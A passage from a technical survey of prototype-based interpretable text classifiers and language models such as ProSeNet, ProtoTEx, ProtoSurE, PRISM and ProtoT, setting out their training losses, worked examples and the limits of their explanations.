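$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_c R_c + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_d R_d + \lambda_1 \sum_{c,i} W_{ci}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy for the correct classes. The evidence loss $R_e$ and the clustering loss $R_c$ are Li and colleagues' penalties $R_1$ and $R_2$, with sums in place of averages: $R_e$ pulls prototypes towards training texts, and $R_c$ pulls training texts towards prototypes. ProSeNet adds a diversity loss:

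$$R_d = \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0,\; d_{\min} - \lVert p_i - p_j\rVert\right)^2$$

This loss penalises prototypes that lie closer together than a chosen distance $d_{\min}$. With $d_{\min} = 1$, two prototypes 0.4 apart add 0.36 to the loss, while two prototypes 0.9 apart add 0.01. Without it, Ming and colleagues often got near-duplicate prototypes when they used more than two or three per class. The last term pushes weights towards zero, so each prototype ends up connected to few classes.

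ProSeNet has no separation loss, which would keep texts away from the prototypes of other classes. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, do use one. They assign every prototype to a class in advance and define two losses for each training text, whose code is $S$:

$$L_{\text{coh}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in F} \lVert S - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \in N} \lVert S - p_j\rVert^2$$

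$F$ contains the $K$ prototypes of the text's own class that are farthest from the text, and $N$ contains the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the prototypes in $N$ move away from the text.

A high $K$ makes the explanations less varied because it pulls many prototypes towards the same text. In a test with 1,000 prototypes, the proportion with a unique nearest training text was highest at $K = 1$ and dropped sharply as $K$ rose, while accuracy improved slightly. The classifier can work well with redundant prototypes, but a reader learns little from seeing the same example several times.

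### Replacing a prototype or naming it

A trained prototype is still a list of numbers. To show it to a reader, researchers look for the training text with the nearest code:

$$x_i^* = \arg\min_x \lVert r(x) - p_i\rVert$$

After every four passes through the training data, ProSeNet replaces each prototype with the encoding of the closest training text, $p_i \leftarrow r(x_i^*)$. Xie and colleagues' model, proto-lm, leaves the prototype vector unchanged and uses the text only to label it.

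Replacement makes the explanation literally true. If the screen shows a similarity of 0.82 next to "Slow service, won't be back", the model measured the distance to that text's code. This holds only if neither the encoder nor the prototypes are trained after the last replacement, because further training separates the codes from the prototypes again. When people choose the prototype texts by hand, Ming and colleagues avoid this separation by recomputing $r(x_i^*)$ with the current encoder at every training step. Replacement can also change predictions, because moving a prototype changes its similarity to every input.

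With naming, the similarity belongs to the prototype and the words belong to a text some distance $\delta$ away. How wrong this can be follows from the triangle inequality:

$$\big|\,\lVert r(x) - p_i\rVert - \delta\,\big| \;\le\; \lVert r(x) - r(x_i^*)\rVert \;\le\; \lVert r(x) - p_i\rVert + \delta$$

In the restaurant example, the review lies $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ from the third prototype. Suppose the complaint this prototype is named after lies 0.5 from it. The distance between the review and the complaint could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, and their similarity anywhere from almost 1 to 0.41. At 0.41, the unfavourable logit would be 1.23, less than the favourable 1.52. A reader would then see the complaint presented as the decisive evidence for an unfavourable prediction, although comparing the review with the complaint itself would have led to a favourable one.

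Naming is therefore acceptable when $\delta$ is small, and researchers can measure $\delta$. Xie and colleagues found that proto-lm's prototypes were, on average, much closer to the texts they were named after than prototypes trained with the loss from Chen and colleagues' bird classifier. An average doesn't show how far any single prototype is from its text, so an explanation that uses names should give the distance for each one.

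### Comparing whole texts

ProSeNet's encoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word, updating a hidden state. The hidden state after the last word is the code, so every comparison is between whole texts. Ming and colleagues give the example input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow". Its similarity to the prototype "good food but worst service" is 0.69, which is multiplied by a weight of 2.1 and adds 1.45 to the logit for the negative class. The prototype "service is really slow" adds 0.33, from a similarity of 0.30 and a weight of 1.1.

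Reviews contain words that are irrelevant to the comparison, so ProSeNet can also shorten its prototypes. A text of 20 words has more than a million possible subsequences, too many to encode, so the method deletes one word at a time and keeps only the three candidates whose codes are closest to the prototype. It then replaces the prototype with the code of the best candidate. On restaurant reviews, this cut the average length from 20.1 words to 15.1 without a significant change in accuracy. The similarity remains exact because the model encodes the shortened text itself. But a prototype is no longer guaranteed to be something a customer wrote, and it can be hard to read, as in "pizza is good but wo n't slow not".

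Ming and colleagues tested ProSeNet on reviews of fewer than 25 words. A longer review might complain about the wait, praise the food, complain about the waiter and conclude that the meal was not worth the money. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) argue in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* that people can hardly see why one text resembles another when both cover several subjects.

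### A path through sentence prototypes

ProtoryNet, a model by Hong and colleagues, encodes each sentence of a text separately, finds the most similar prototype and sets the similarities to all the others to zero. A review of ten sentences becomes a sequence of ten prototypes, each with its similarity to the matching sentence. An LSTM processes this sequence, and further layers turn its output into a prediction.

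Each sentence is matched to a single prototype, which a reader can check. The number of prototypes can also be small. Hong and colleagues trained with 200 prototypes, removed those that rarely or never matched a sentence in a validation set, and retrained the layers after the prototypes. For Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 prototypes matched no sentence, and 14 were enough to keep the original accuracy. Each of the six datasets needed between 7 and 23 prototypes.

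The LSTM lets the model use the order of the sentences, but the logit is no longer a linear sum that can be divided among the prototypes. Hong and colleagues tried replacing the LSTM with an average, logistic regression or a decision tree, and each was less accurate on every dataset. They conclude that the LSTM is necessary because the position of a sentiment matters. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the simpler models received only a sentiment score for each matched prototype, whereas the LSTM received information about which prototype each sentence had matched and how closely.

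Each prototype's sentiment score comes from running it through the trained model as if it were a complete review. Hong and colleagues plot these scores sentence by sentence to show how a review moves between positive and negative. The LSTM does not use the scores, so the plot does not show how the model reached its prediction. One favourable review contains the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it". ProtoryNet matched it to a prototype about a customer who would rather spend that kind of money somewhere with good service. That prototype scores only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the plotted line drops sharply even though the sentence recommends the restaurant.

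It is also unclear whether each sentence in the list replaces its prototype or only names it. Hong and colleagues write that they project the prototypes every ten epochs, but their summary of the procedure includes only one projection, after the final retraining, and their formula selects a sentence without changing the prototype's vector.

### Classes marked by absent features

*ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier designed for tasks in which only one class has typical features. Favourable and unfavourable reviews each have typical phrases. Sentences with propaganda may share exaggeration or loaded language, but sentences without it share only the absence of these features. The paper tests the classifier on 21,230 sentences from news articles, about 65% of them free of propaganda.

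If all the prototypes stand for kinds of propaganda, the model can recognise a harmless sentence only by its distance from every one of them. ProtoTEx instead has 20 prototypes, one of which represents the whole negative class. Its training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and move each prototype towards its nearest training sentence of the same class.
2. Hold the prototypes fixed and train the encoder and the linear layer, pulling each sentence towards its nearest prototype of the same class while also minimising the classification loss.

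Within each phase, training switches between the two classes so that harmless sentences form their own cluster around the negative prototype. After training, negative examples lay closest to the negative prototype and propaganda lay closest to the other prototypes. This version also classified better than a simple one without a negative prototype. The simple version also lacked the alternating phases, so the comparison does not show how much the negative prototype contributed.

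Using a single negative prototype works better for classification than for explanation. ProtoTEx interprets its prototypes through nearby training examples but never replaces the prototypes with those examples. The negative prototype has only one nearest training sentence, so a reader who asks why the model found no propaganda gets the same main example every time. That sentence shows what ordinary text looks like but cannot show which feature was missing from the input.

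Two further choices affect how far one can trust the sum. ProtoTEx passes distances, not similarities, to its linear layer, and Das and colleagues removed the constant that such layers usually add, so that all the information has to pass through the prototypes. They also normalise the distances, which made the prototypes much more varied. The five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes included 88 different sentences with normalisation and 17 without it, out of a possible 100. But instance normalisation, as usually defined, rescales the numbers for one input by their own mean and spread. The term for one prototype then depends on the input's distances to all the other prototypes, so removing a prototype is no longer the same as subtracting its term. Backpacks omit a similar rescaling of their final hidden state for this reason.

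### Choosing the words to compare

Das and colleagues' explanations show similar sentences but not which words made them similar. Proto-lm adds a layer that weighs the tokens before the comparison. For the hidden state $h_t$ of each token, it computes a weight $\alpha_t$ and then a weighted sum, which serves as the code of the text:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t\big(w \cdot \tanh(A h_t + b)\big), \qquad S = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

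The model measures the similarity between $S$ and each prototype as the inverse of the distance between them. An explanation can highlight the tokens with the largest weights, both in the input and in the training texts that represent the prototypes.

A Transformer's hidden states mix information from several words, so a strong highlight on "dull" does not mean that this word alone caused the match. The model also computes only one set of word weights per text and uses it for every prototype. If a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, the highlights cannot show which words matched the prototype for good acting.

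ProtoLens, which Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, present, selects a separate span of words for each prototype:

1. Cut the text into overlapping windows, typically of five words, and compute the cosine similarity of each window to the prototype. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths.
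2. Feed these similarities into a small network that outputs the centre and width of a span.
3. Mask the words outside the span and encode what is left.
4. Compare the new code with the prototype, again by cosine, and pass the similarities for all prototypes to a logistic regression.

In a favourable film review, one prototype selected "highly entertaining flick", with a similarity of 0.708, and another selected "some great actors playing these characters", with 0.730. The encoder processes the span on its own in the third step, so the masked words cannot leak into the span's code, whereas in proto-lm they can. They still influence where the span lies, through the small network in the second step.

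ProtoLens's method of tying prototypes to text falls between replacing and naming. During training, it finds the three sentences nearest to a prototype in a pool of typical examples and averages their codes. It then moves the prototype towards this average, by a fixed step if the prototype is far away and almost all the way if it is close. A reader sees the three sentences, but even when the prototype sits exactly on the average, no sentence has that code. A span can score highly by being moderately similar to all three sentences without being very similar to any.

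Wei and Zhu also use a diversity loss, but their printed formula adds up the distances between prototypes, so minimising it would draw the prototypes together. The sign is probably a misprint, since they say the loss is meant to keep the prototypes distinct, and removing it lowered accuracy.

### A prototype model that imitates a language model

The classifiers described so far explain their own predictions. In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) use a prototype classifier to explain the predictions of an ordinary large language model, which still makes the predictions itself. Their method, ProtoSurE, uses distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. It needs sample texts and the language model's labels for them, but not the correct labels.

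ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and encodes each one. A post-hoc tool estimates how much each token influenced the language model, and ProtoSurE uses these scores to steer the encoder's attention towards the influential ones. The prototypes start as the centres of clusters of training sentences. ProtoSurE computes each sentence's cosine similarity to every prototype, converts the similarities into logits with a linear layer, and adds up the logits of all the sentences. In an example hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype with a weight of 0.95, which adds 0.87 to the positive logit. Two more sentences, about staff and breakfast, add 0.70 and 0.45. The training loss favours agreement with the language model's label, at least one close sentence for each prototype, and little overlap between prototypes. After training, each prototype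 gets the name of its nearest sentence.

How closely the copy follows the original varies a good deal. The figures below give the percentage of texts on which ProtoSurE and the language model chose the same label:

| Language model | Film reviews | Hotel reviews | DBPedia topics | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 90.7 | 70.2 | 80.1 |
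| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 87.0 |

The twelve values average 89.0%, although their printed average is 87.4%. Wei and colleagues elsewhere report 89.6% over four models. Little data was enough in some cases, such as the 128 hotel reviews that gave 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B. Steering by token scores raised average agreement by only 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

Agreement on labels is also a weak test of an explanation, as Rudin's example of the re-arrest score showed. Wei and colleagues therefore ran sentence-level erasure tests, comparing ProtoSurE with four post-hoc methods whose token scores they summed within each sentence. Removing the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest reduced the language model's confidence by 0.192 on average, compared with 0.138 for the best of the other methods. ProtoSurE also had the best average on the other erasure measures, though it did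 not do best for every combination of model and dataset. Some margins were small. On average, 70% of the sentences had to be removed in ProtoSurE's order before the prediction changed, compared with 72% for the next-best method. For the closed model GPT-4o-mini, removing the top sentences lowered confidence by just 0.005.

ProtoSurE thus identifies influential sentences somewhat better than the alternatives. But the language model never compares anything with the prototypes, so an explanation such as "This sentence resembles the cleanliness prototype" describes only the copy. For Llama-3.2-3B on DBPedia, the copy gives a different label from the language model in three cases out of ten. The advantage is that the user can keep a language model that was not designed to be interpretable.

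### What the similarity leaves unexplained

As in the image classifiers, the similarity is exact, but an opaque encoder produces the codes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that proto-lm can be no more interpretable than the language model beneath it. Two reviews may have a similarity of 0.82 because both complain about service, because both are short, or because both are unfavourable for quite different reasons, and a reader can't tell which from the score.

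A prototype match can be puzzling. In an unfavourable film review from Wei and Zhu's examples, ProtoLens matched the words "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype about films that viewers had to force themselves to sit through, with a similarity of 0.676. One of the three sentences shown for that prototype is about someone who stopped watching halfway. The two texts share a general subject but differ on whether the viewer finished the film. The explanation doesn't show which aspect produced the score.

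Training can make the problem worse. The classification loss encourages an encoder to give texts of the same class similar codes, and the clustering loss pulls those codes towards the prototypes. In the extreme case, the encoder would map every favourable review to one point and every unfavourable review to another. Two prototypes would then classify perfectly, and replacement would make each one the code of a real review. But the encoder would have fully separated the classes before any comparison with a prototype, and every favourable review would get the same explanation.

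Hong and colleagues found that ProtoryNet needed only a few prototypes when they trained its encoder along with the rest of the model. They attribute this to training, which can move sentences towards the prototypes they match. When they kept the encoder fixed, the model needed more prototypes to cover the same sentences and was less accurate on all six datasets. A fixed encoder is no more transparent, but the similarities it computes do not depend on the labels that the prototypes are supposed to explain.

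## Next-word predictors built on prototypes

A prototype classifier needs a weight for each pair of prototype and class, so ProtoTEx, with 20 prototypes and two classes, needs only 40. A language model has to score its whole vocabulary at every position, and 20 prototypes could not cover the patterns of ordinary language. Two models from 2026 make prototypes practical for next-word prediction. PRISM uses them to split up the final hidden state, and ProtoT uses them to carry information from one position in the text to another.

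### Prototypes in the hidden space

The direct extension of ProtoPNet to language would give each prototype its own score for every token. In *PRISM*, an early account of the model, Ley and Adebayo (2025) calculate that this would require 100 million extra weights for 2,000 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The largest PRISM model, with 16,384 prototypes, would need about 823 million, more than half the size of its entire Transformer.

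PRISM avoids this by making each prototype a vector $p_i$ of the same length as the hidden state. The model's existing output matrix $W$ then turns each prototype into a list of token scores, $Wp_i$, which Ley and colleagues call the prototype's logit signature. Each of the 16,384 prototypes has 1,600 numbers, so together they add only 26 million parameters, or 1.7%. In small experiments on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the direct design took up to three times as long to reach the same perplexity.

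A prototype has only 1,600 adjustable numbers but produces more than 50,000 scores, so it can't give high scores to just any set of tokens. If "love" and "care" have similar rows in $W$, a prototype that raises the score of one will usually raise the score of the other. So when the top words of a signature form a neat group, this may be partly due to the output matrix rather than the prototype.

### How PRISM splits a prediction

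PRISM leaves the Transformer unchanged up to the final hidden state $z$. The prototype layer then works in five steps:

1. Compare: compute the cosine similarity between $z$ and every prototype, $c_i = \frac{z \cdot p_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$.
2. Select: set negative similarities to zero (an operation called ReLU), keep the $k$ largest, and set the others to zero too. The results are the activations $a_i$.
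3. Reconstruct: add up the active prototypes, each multiplied by its activation, $\hat z = \sum_i a_i p_i$.
4. Keep the remainder: the residual is $r = z - \hat z$.
5. Score: multiply both parts by the output matrix.

The last step gives the logits as a sum:

$$\ell = Wz = Wr + \sum_i a_i\,Wp_i$$

For a toy version, take a hidden state of two numbers, $z = (3, 4)$, and an output matrix that uses the first number as the logit of "bit" and the second as the logit of "help". The bank contains the prototypes $(2, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and $k$ is 2. The similarities are 0.6, 0.8 and −0.6, so the third prototype drops out:

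| Part | "bit" | "help" |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2, 0), activation 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Prototype (0, 3), activation 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Residual | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Logit | 3.0 | 4.0 |

An activation lies between 0 and 1, so the size of a contribution also depends on the length of the prototype vector. As with a Backpack sense, context cannot reverse a prototype's effect, because activations are never negative. Ley and Adebayo chose non-negative activations so that explanations would consist of positive evidence ("this looks like that") rather than subtractions. But a signature can contain negative scores, so resembling a prototype can still count against a token.

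PRISM also keeps the rescaling of the final hidden state that a Backpack has to omit. It can do so because it splits the hidden state after the rescaling, when only a linear step remains.

The largest model activates at most 32 prototypes for each token it predicts, and the smaller models activate up to 256. Both numbers are much smaller than the 8,192 terms of a Backpack with a full context, but 256 prototypes is still a lot to read for a single word.

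### Four training losses

Ley and colleagues train the Transformer and the prototypes together, starting from random prototypes. The objective has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{REC}} L_{\text{REC}} + \lambda_1 L_{R_1} + \lambda_2 L_{R_2}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy for the next token. $L_{\text{REC}}$ is the average squared length of the residual, so it rewards a bank that reproduces hidden states well. The other two are clustering losses. For a batch with $T$ positions and a bank of $K$ prototypes, with $a_{t,i}$ for the activation of prototype $i$ at position $t$, they are

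$$L_{R_1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min_t\,(-a_{t,i}), \qquad L_{R_2} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_i\,(-a_{t,i})$$

These are Li and colleagues' two penalties, which pull prototypes and training examples towards each other, with similarity in place of squared distance. In this form, a prototype that is outside the top $k$ at every position has zero activation, so the penalties do not pull on it. Ley and Adebayo's version used plain cosine similarity, which avoids this problem.

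The first two losses alone would produce a plain sparse dictionary, whose vectors only have to reconstruct hidden states in combination. Suppose the real hidden states are $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$, and the dictionary contains $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$. Activations of 0.8 and 0.6 reproduce the first state exactly, and 0.6 and 0.8 reproduce the second, so the reconstruction loss is zero. But neither vector points in the direction of a real state, and both are active for both states, so a reader looking for passages typical of either vector would find the same two.

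Clustering turns the two vectors towards the hidden states $(4, 3)$ and $(3, 4)$. Each vector then points in the same direction as a real state, and one can illustrate it with the passage that produced that state. But the two directions are so close that both prototypes are active for both states, and their contributions overlap. Even with the best choice of vector lengths, the residual is about 14% as long as the hidden state. Clustering can therefore produce prototypes that real text can illustrate but make the reconstruction worse.

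ProSeNet needed a diversity loss to keep its prototypes apart. Ley and Adebayo describe an optional diversity loss for PRISM that penalises the squared cosine similarity between prototypes, and they report that it gave the prototypes more distinct roles. Ley and colleagues leave it out of their later training runs.

PRISM also has no replacement step. In a text classifier, a training text has one correct label, so its code can stand in for a prototype of that class. A hidden state in a language model comes with one observed next token but usually represents a range of possible next tokens. Ley and colleagues therefore treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster and use the nearest passages only to name it. In the larger runs, the average cosine similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state in held-out text was between 0.94 and 1.00. A similarity of 0.94 corresponds to an angle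 of about 20 degrees, so the hidden states of the displayed passages can differ somewhat from the prototype used in the calculation.

### One prediction in parts

Ley and colleagues illustrate the split with a TinyStories model that has 1,024 prototypes and activates 16 at a time. The context is "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little", and the likely next words include "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience". Four of the active prototypes account for much of the pattern:

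| Prototype | Apparent role | Words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | completing a set phrase | bit |
| 76 | practical action | help, work, fix |
| 884 | repair in an abstract sense | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| 497 | social support | help, love, patience |

"Help", which fits a story about mending something, gets most of its score from prototypes 76 and 497. "Bit", which completes the common phrase "a little bit", gets most of its score from prototype 605. A list of probabilities would not show that these two likely words draw on different prototypes. The training passages nearest to prototype 884 are about care and love, effort, and creativity, which matches its signature.

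The display names only four of the active prototypes and combines the other twelve and the residual into a single column. Their separate contributions are available from the calculation but are not shown.

The split also doesn't show which words in the context activated each prototype. The hidden state already combines the whole sentence, so readers can't assume that "a little" activated prototype 605 and "fixed" activated prototype 76.

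### A split that leaves the prediction unchanged

In the fifth step, PRISM adds the residual back. Since $\hat z + r$ always equals $z$, the logits are the same ones an ordinary output layer would compute from that hidden state, as Ley and Adebayo state. Deleting the prototype bank from a trained PRISM model would therefore not change its predictions.

The architecture therefore does not limit what the model can compute. Any Transformer with this kind of output layer becomes a PRISM model once someone attaches a bank to it, even a random one. A Backpack's weighted sum, by contrast, restricts its possible outputs. If PRISM has a worse perplexity than a matched baseline, the cause must be training rather than a limit on what the architecture can express.

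The same prediction can also be split in many ways. In the toy example, a bank with the single prototype $(3, 4)$ would explain the whole prediction with an activation of 1, leaving a residual of zero. A bank with only $(-1, 0)$ would explain none of it, so the residual would be the whole prediction. The logits would be 3 and 4 in both cases. Because the sum is exact for any bank, an exact sum is not evidence that the bank is good.

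Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to an already trained TinyStories Transformer in five ways, varying the losses and whether a small extra layer could adjust the hidden states. The cross-entropy hardly varied, from 1.227 to 1.249, but the prototypes' share of the support for the correct token ranged from 60% to 72%. The output matrix could also change, so the five models did not make identical predictions. A PRISM model trained from scratch had a similar cross-entropy of 1.251, and its prototypes supplied 94% of the support.

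That difference has to come from the losses. If training follows the formula as written, moving a prototype changes its own contribution and the residual by equal and opposite amounts. The logits stay the same, so the cross-entropy gives the prototypes no gradient, and they learn only from the reconstruction and clustering losses. These losses also depend on the hidden states, so they push the Transformer to produce states that a few prototypes can reproduce.

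There is some evidence that this pressure also affects the hidden states before the output. Ley and colleagues tested how well the similarity of two hidden states predicts whether the two positions share an active prototype, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over the last layers, the score rose from 0.718 to 0.939 in PRISM and from 0.296 to 0.597 in an ordinary Transformer. The test used PRISM's own active prototypes to define which positions matched, which gives PRISM an advantage, especially at the final layer, so its high score before that layer is more informative.

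### How much the residual contributes

Measuring or editing a prototype's effect requires holding the residual at its original value, because the residual would otherwise absorb the change. With the residual fixed, removing prototype $i$ subtracts exactly $a_i Wp_i$ from the logits.

Ley and colleagues compared the two parts of the sum, the prototype reconstruction and the residual, by removing each in turn. In the TinyStories model with 16 active prototypes, removing the residual raised the cross-entropy by 0.636, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.9. Removing the prototypes raised it by 8.076, which multiplies perplexity by more than 3,000. Most of the information the output layer uses is therefore in the reconstruction.

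Using fewer active prototypes makes the explanation shorter and easier to read, but leaves more of the prediction to the residual, which has no label. Removing the residual multiplied perplexity by 2.6 with 8 active prototypes and by 1.2 with 64.

A small residual also does not mean that the prototypes make sense. Any set of vectors that compresses the hidden states accurately would pass this test, including the vectors $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$ in the earlier example. The prototypes dominated in this way even in a model trained without the clustering losses.

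### How ProtoT passes information along

PRISM applies its prototypes after the Transformer has processed the whole context. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes during that processing. Its model, ProtoT, follows the design of LLaMA-3, a widely used Transformer, but replaces self-attention in every layer with 32 channels, each governed by its own prototype. Ley and colleagues point out that "prototype" has a different meaning here. ProtoT's prototypes are trained vectors that direct the flow of information, and no loss pulls them towards real training examples.

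In self-attention, each position compares itself with the earlier positions and takes information from the ones it matches. In ProtoT, each position writes information to the channels, and later positions read it from there. Let $x_j$ be the vector at position $j$ when it enters the layer, and $P_k$ the prototype of channel $k$. The write gate determines how much position $j$ writes to channel $k$:

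$$s_{jk} = \frac{\exp(x_j \cdot P_k/\tau_w)}{\sum_{m=1}^{32}\exp(x_j \cdot P_m/\tau_w)}$$

The temperature $\tau_w$ is a learned number that controls how strongly the gate prefers the best-matching channel. For a later position $i$, the content of channel $k$ is an average of what earlier positions have written, with less weight on older material:

$$c_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,s_{jk}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,s_{jk}}$$

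$V$ is a learned matrix that turns $x_j$ into the value to be stored. The decay $\beta_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1, different for each channel. Finally, the read gate $g_{ik}$ determines how much position $i$ takes from each channel, and another matrix $U$ produces the output $y_i$:

$$g_{ik} = \frac{\exp(Qx_i \cdot P_k/\tau_r)}{\sum_{m=1}^{32}\exp(Qx_i \cdot P_m/\tau_r)}, \qquad y_i = U\sum_{k=1}^{32} g_{ik}\,c_{ik}$$

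The matrix $Q$ lets a position read from different channels than it writes to. In both gates, the weights over the 32 channels add up to 1. For example, when writing, the word "flu" might put a weight of 0.7 on one channel and spread the remaining 0.3 among the others, and a later position might take half of its information from that channel.

Substituting the second formula into the last one shows how much each earlier token counts at position $i$:

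$$y_i = U\sum_{j<i} w_{ij}\,Vx_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{32} g_{ik}\,\frac{\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,s_{jk}}{\sum_{m<i}\beta_k^{\,i-m}\,s_{mk}}$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1 over the earlier tokens, like the weights of an attention head. But position $i$ can influence them only by choosing among channels. If "Anna" and "Maria" have both written to a channel for names, every position that reads this channel at that point gets the same blend of the two, whereas self-attention could pick out "Anna" alone.

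ProtoT's constraint is more severe than PRISM's because it limits what the finished model can compute. Yordanov and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck at the channels is why the model gains less from longer contexts. But the model doesn't have to store or revisit earlier positions. Each layer needs only running totals for the numerator and denominator in each channel, and it can update both from the previous token alone. The computation needed to generate each token therefore stays the same however long the text is.

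### How long a channel keeps information

Each additional token multiplies the coefficient of older material in channel $k$ by $\beta_k$. The half-life $h_k$ is the number of tokens after which the coefficient has fallen by half:

$$\beta_k^{\,h_k} = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h_k = -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln \beta_k}$$

A decay of 0.9 gives a half-life of $0.693/0.105 \approx 6.6$ tokens, and a decay of 0.99 gives $0.693/0.01005 \approx 69$. After 20 tokens, the coefficient has fallen to 12% of its original value in the first channel but only to 82% in the second.

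In Yordanov and colleagues' larger model, the middle half of the prototypes had half-lives between 7.8 and 13.4 tokens, so most channels weight text from the current sentence or the one before most heavily. A few prototypes have far shorter half-lives. One in a late layer had a half-life of 0.14 tokens, a decay of about 0.007, so its channel usually contains little except the previous token.

The half-life describes a token's coefficient, not its share of the average, because the formula divides by the sum of all coefficients. For example, if the first token of a text writes 0.8 to a channel with a decay of 0.9 and the next 19 tokens each write 0.1, the first token's share after 20 tokens is 11%. If those 19 tokens each write only 0.001, its share is 93%. A channel that few tokens write to strongly can therefore keep information well beyond its half-life.

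The division also means that a channel always delivers a full average, even if every token so far has written almost nothing to it. The read gate depends only on the current position and the prototypes, so it cannot reflect whether the channel contains strong or weak matches. Interpreting a high read weight for an "illness" channel therefore also requires checking that the text so far contains something about illness.

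### Why a channel tends to specialise

A plain-language summary of *Prototype Transformer* compares the prototypes to "shared concept channels". The formulas don't assign concepts to channels, so any specialisation has to come from training.

Training tends to turn the prototypes towards different kinds of content because each channel averages what is written to it. Suppose that words about illness and words about dates write to the same channel. A later position then gets a mixture of both, even if its prediction depends on only one. Predictions improve if the two kinds of words write to different channels. The read gate strengthens this tendency because it uses the same prototypes. A position whose prediction depends on a date must be able to select the channel that dates write to, and this is easier if the channel contains little else.

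This is only a tendency. In the larger model, each stored value has 256 numbers. If the information about illness lies along one direction $u$ and the information about dates along a perpendicular direction $v$, their average $0.5u + 0.5v$ still contains both at half strength, and later layers could separate them. Language has many more than 32 subjects, so some channels must serve several. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some prototypes respond to unrelated themes and that their labels are approximate. They chose 32 because doubling the number slowed the model by a third and barely improved perplexity.

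Training can concentrate too much weight on one channel. In an early version of the first layer, a single channel received 37% of the weight. Three changes reduced this to 8%: using the same gate for reading and writing in that layer, starting from a different temperature, and, most effectively, adding a small convolution that combines each stored value with those of the four preceding tokens.

### What stays opaque in ProtoT

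The gates show which channels a position writes to and reads from, but not what information passes through them. If "flu" writes to a channel with weight 0.7, the stored value is $V$ times a vector of 512 numbers, and neither $V$ nor the vector has labels. In the first two layers, the convolution adds information from neighbouring tokens to this value. From the second layer on, the vector at "flu" already contains information from earlier words, so its write weight no longer reflects that word alone. The caution about treating attention weights as explanations therefore also applies to the gate weights.

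After the channels, the output passes through an ordinary nonlinear feed-forward network, and the larger model repeats this process through twelve layers. So although one can calculate a channel's exact contribution to $y_i$, one cannot divide the final logits among the channels. Each layer multiplies $y_i$ by a learned number before adding it to the running hidden state. A value close to zero shows that the layer's channels have little effect, however sensible their gates look.

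### Which questions each design can answer

| | PRISM | ProtoT |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the prototypes | after the last layer | in every layer, instead of self-attention |
| Number in the largest model tested | 16,384, at most 32 active at once | 384 (32 in each of 12 layers), all active to some degree |
| Link to training text | clustering losses and nearest passages | passages with the strongest write weights |
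| Exact quantities | contributions to every logit | gate weights and each position's share of a channel |
| Main opaque part | the Transformer that activates the prototypes | the stored values and the feed-forward networks |

For the sentence about Timmy, PRISM can show exactly how prototypes make "help" score higher or lower than "glue", but not whether the word "breaks" played any part. A ProtoT model could show which channels the position of "breaks" wrote to in each layer and how strongly the last position read from them, but not how much this added to the logit of "help".

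Ley and colleagues propose extending PRISM by also placing prototypes inside the Transformer's layers, to trace which earlier prototypes activated the ones at the output. They suggest estimating these connections because nonlinear layers would lie between the two sets. One method they suggest is to measure how the output prototypes respond to small changes in the earlier ones. These estimates would be approximate, unlike the exact sum at the output.

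## Accuracy costs in matched training runs

A Backpack, PRISM or ProtoT can predict worse than an ordinary model, and the only way to find out is to train both. The result depends on what the researchers hold equal. They can match the Transformer, the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the running time, but rarely all four at once. A design may be as accurate as the ordinary model only because it has more parameters, or it may need few extra parameters but much more text.

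### What each comparison holds equal

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks in three sizes, Micro, Mini and Small, each alongside an ordinary Transformer with the same specification as the network that computes the Backpack's weights. All the models trained on 52 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of the web pages behind GPT-2, and so made about five passes through the collection. They shared a vocabulary, a batch size and a context length of 512 tokens. A Backpack adds sense vectors to the Transformer, so it is the larger model in each pair, with 40 million parameters against 30 million for Micro, 100 million against 70 million for Mini, and 170 million against 124 million for Small. Hewitt and colleagues trained only one Small model of each kind and used default training settings without tuning them, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

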